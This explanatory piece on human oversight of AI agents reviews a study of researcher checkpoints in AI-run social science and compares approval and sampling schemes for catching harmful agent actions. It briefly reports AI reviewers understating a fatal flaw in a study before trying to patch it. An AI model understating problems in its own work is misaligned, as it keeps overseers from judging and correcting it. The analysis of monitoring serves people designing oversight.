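Checking helps only if the person can recognise and fix errors. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested whether human checkpoints make research by AI more reliable. Its AI system carried out social science studies from the research question to the draft paper. In one version, a researcher had to approve the question, the method and publication. This version had critical failures in 16 per cent of runs, compared with 72 per cent for a version with no checkpoints.

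Human checkpoints can't be credited with the whole improvement, because the version that had them also used fixed code for data and statistics instead of letting the AI write its own. A smaller test separated the two changes. With fixed code, checkpoints reduced failures from 7 to 4 in 20 runs. With AI-written code, they reduced failures from 14 to 9 in 20 runs. Overall, failures fell from 21 to 13 in 40 runs, which is encouraging but could still be due to chance.

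Zhu and colleagues also count failures in a way that favours the checkpoints. They did not count a run as a failure if the researcher refused to publish because of a flaw. A researcher who rejected every paper as flawed would therefore have had no failures, though the rule makes sense if the aim is to keep bad papers out of journals.

A good checkpoint lets a person stop a flawed study, as the researcher did in one case by refusing to publish. The system had tried to measure how a Chinese rural health insurance scheme affected inflammation by comparing rural people with city dwellers. The two groups were already following different trends before the scheme began, so the comparison could not show the effect of the insurance. The AI reviewers noticed the problem but at first understated it and tried to repair the study.

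Rejecting the question or the method would have wasted less work than rejecting a finished paper. The first two checkpoints also came before the researcher could see the results, so she couldn't favour a method because she liked its answer. Claude Code users reject far more plans than commands, which suggests that they also make most of their useful objections early.

### Every action, risky actions or a sample

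An organisation that uses agents can have a person approve every action, approve only the risky ones, or check a sample afterwards. The table compares these options for a company whose agents take 1,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful. The first row uses the catch rate from Anthropic's experiment. The second assumes that software flags 9 of the harmful actions and 21 harmless ones, and that the reviewer rejects 8 of the 9 harmful ones.

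| Arrangement | Actions a person examines | Harmful actions stopped in time |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 1,000 | 1 or 2 |
| Approve flagged actions | 30 | 8 |
| Check a random sample afterwards | 50 | 0 |

The high catch rate in the second row is an assumption, but there are two reasons to expect an improvement. The reviewer has time to investigate 30 actions, and because nearly a third of them are harmful, she is not looking for something rare.

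Risk-based approval depends on where the company sets the threshold for review. Yorke found that the same confidence threshold would have sent between 0.9 and 41 per cent of GPT-4o's results to a person, depending on how the system requested the answer. A company therefore has to test the threshold on its own system.

A simpler rule is to have a person approve only the actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of agents' actions on its service for other companies appeared irreversible, so a person would approve about 8 of every 1,000.

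Checking a sample afterwards can't prevent harm, so it suits actions that the company can reverse. Its main advantage is that it can show how often the agents go wrong. In the example, a random daily sample of 50 has about a 40 per cent chance of including at least one harmful action, and over ten days the chance rises to 99 per cent.

Sampling can also find harmful actions that the software failed to flag, but this takes much longer. If 970 actions go through unflagged each day and one of them is harmful, a company that checks 50 of the 970 daily would need about 57 days to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one harmful action.
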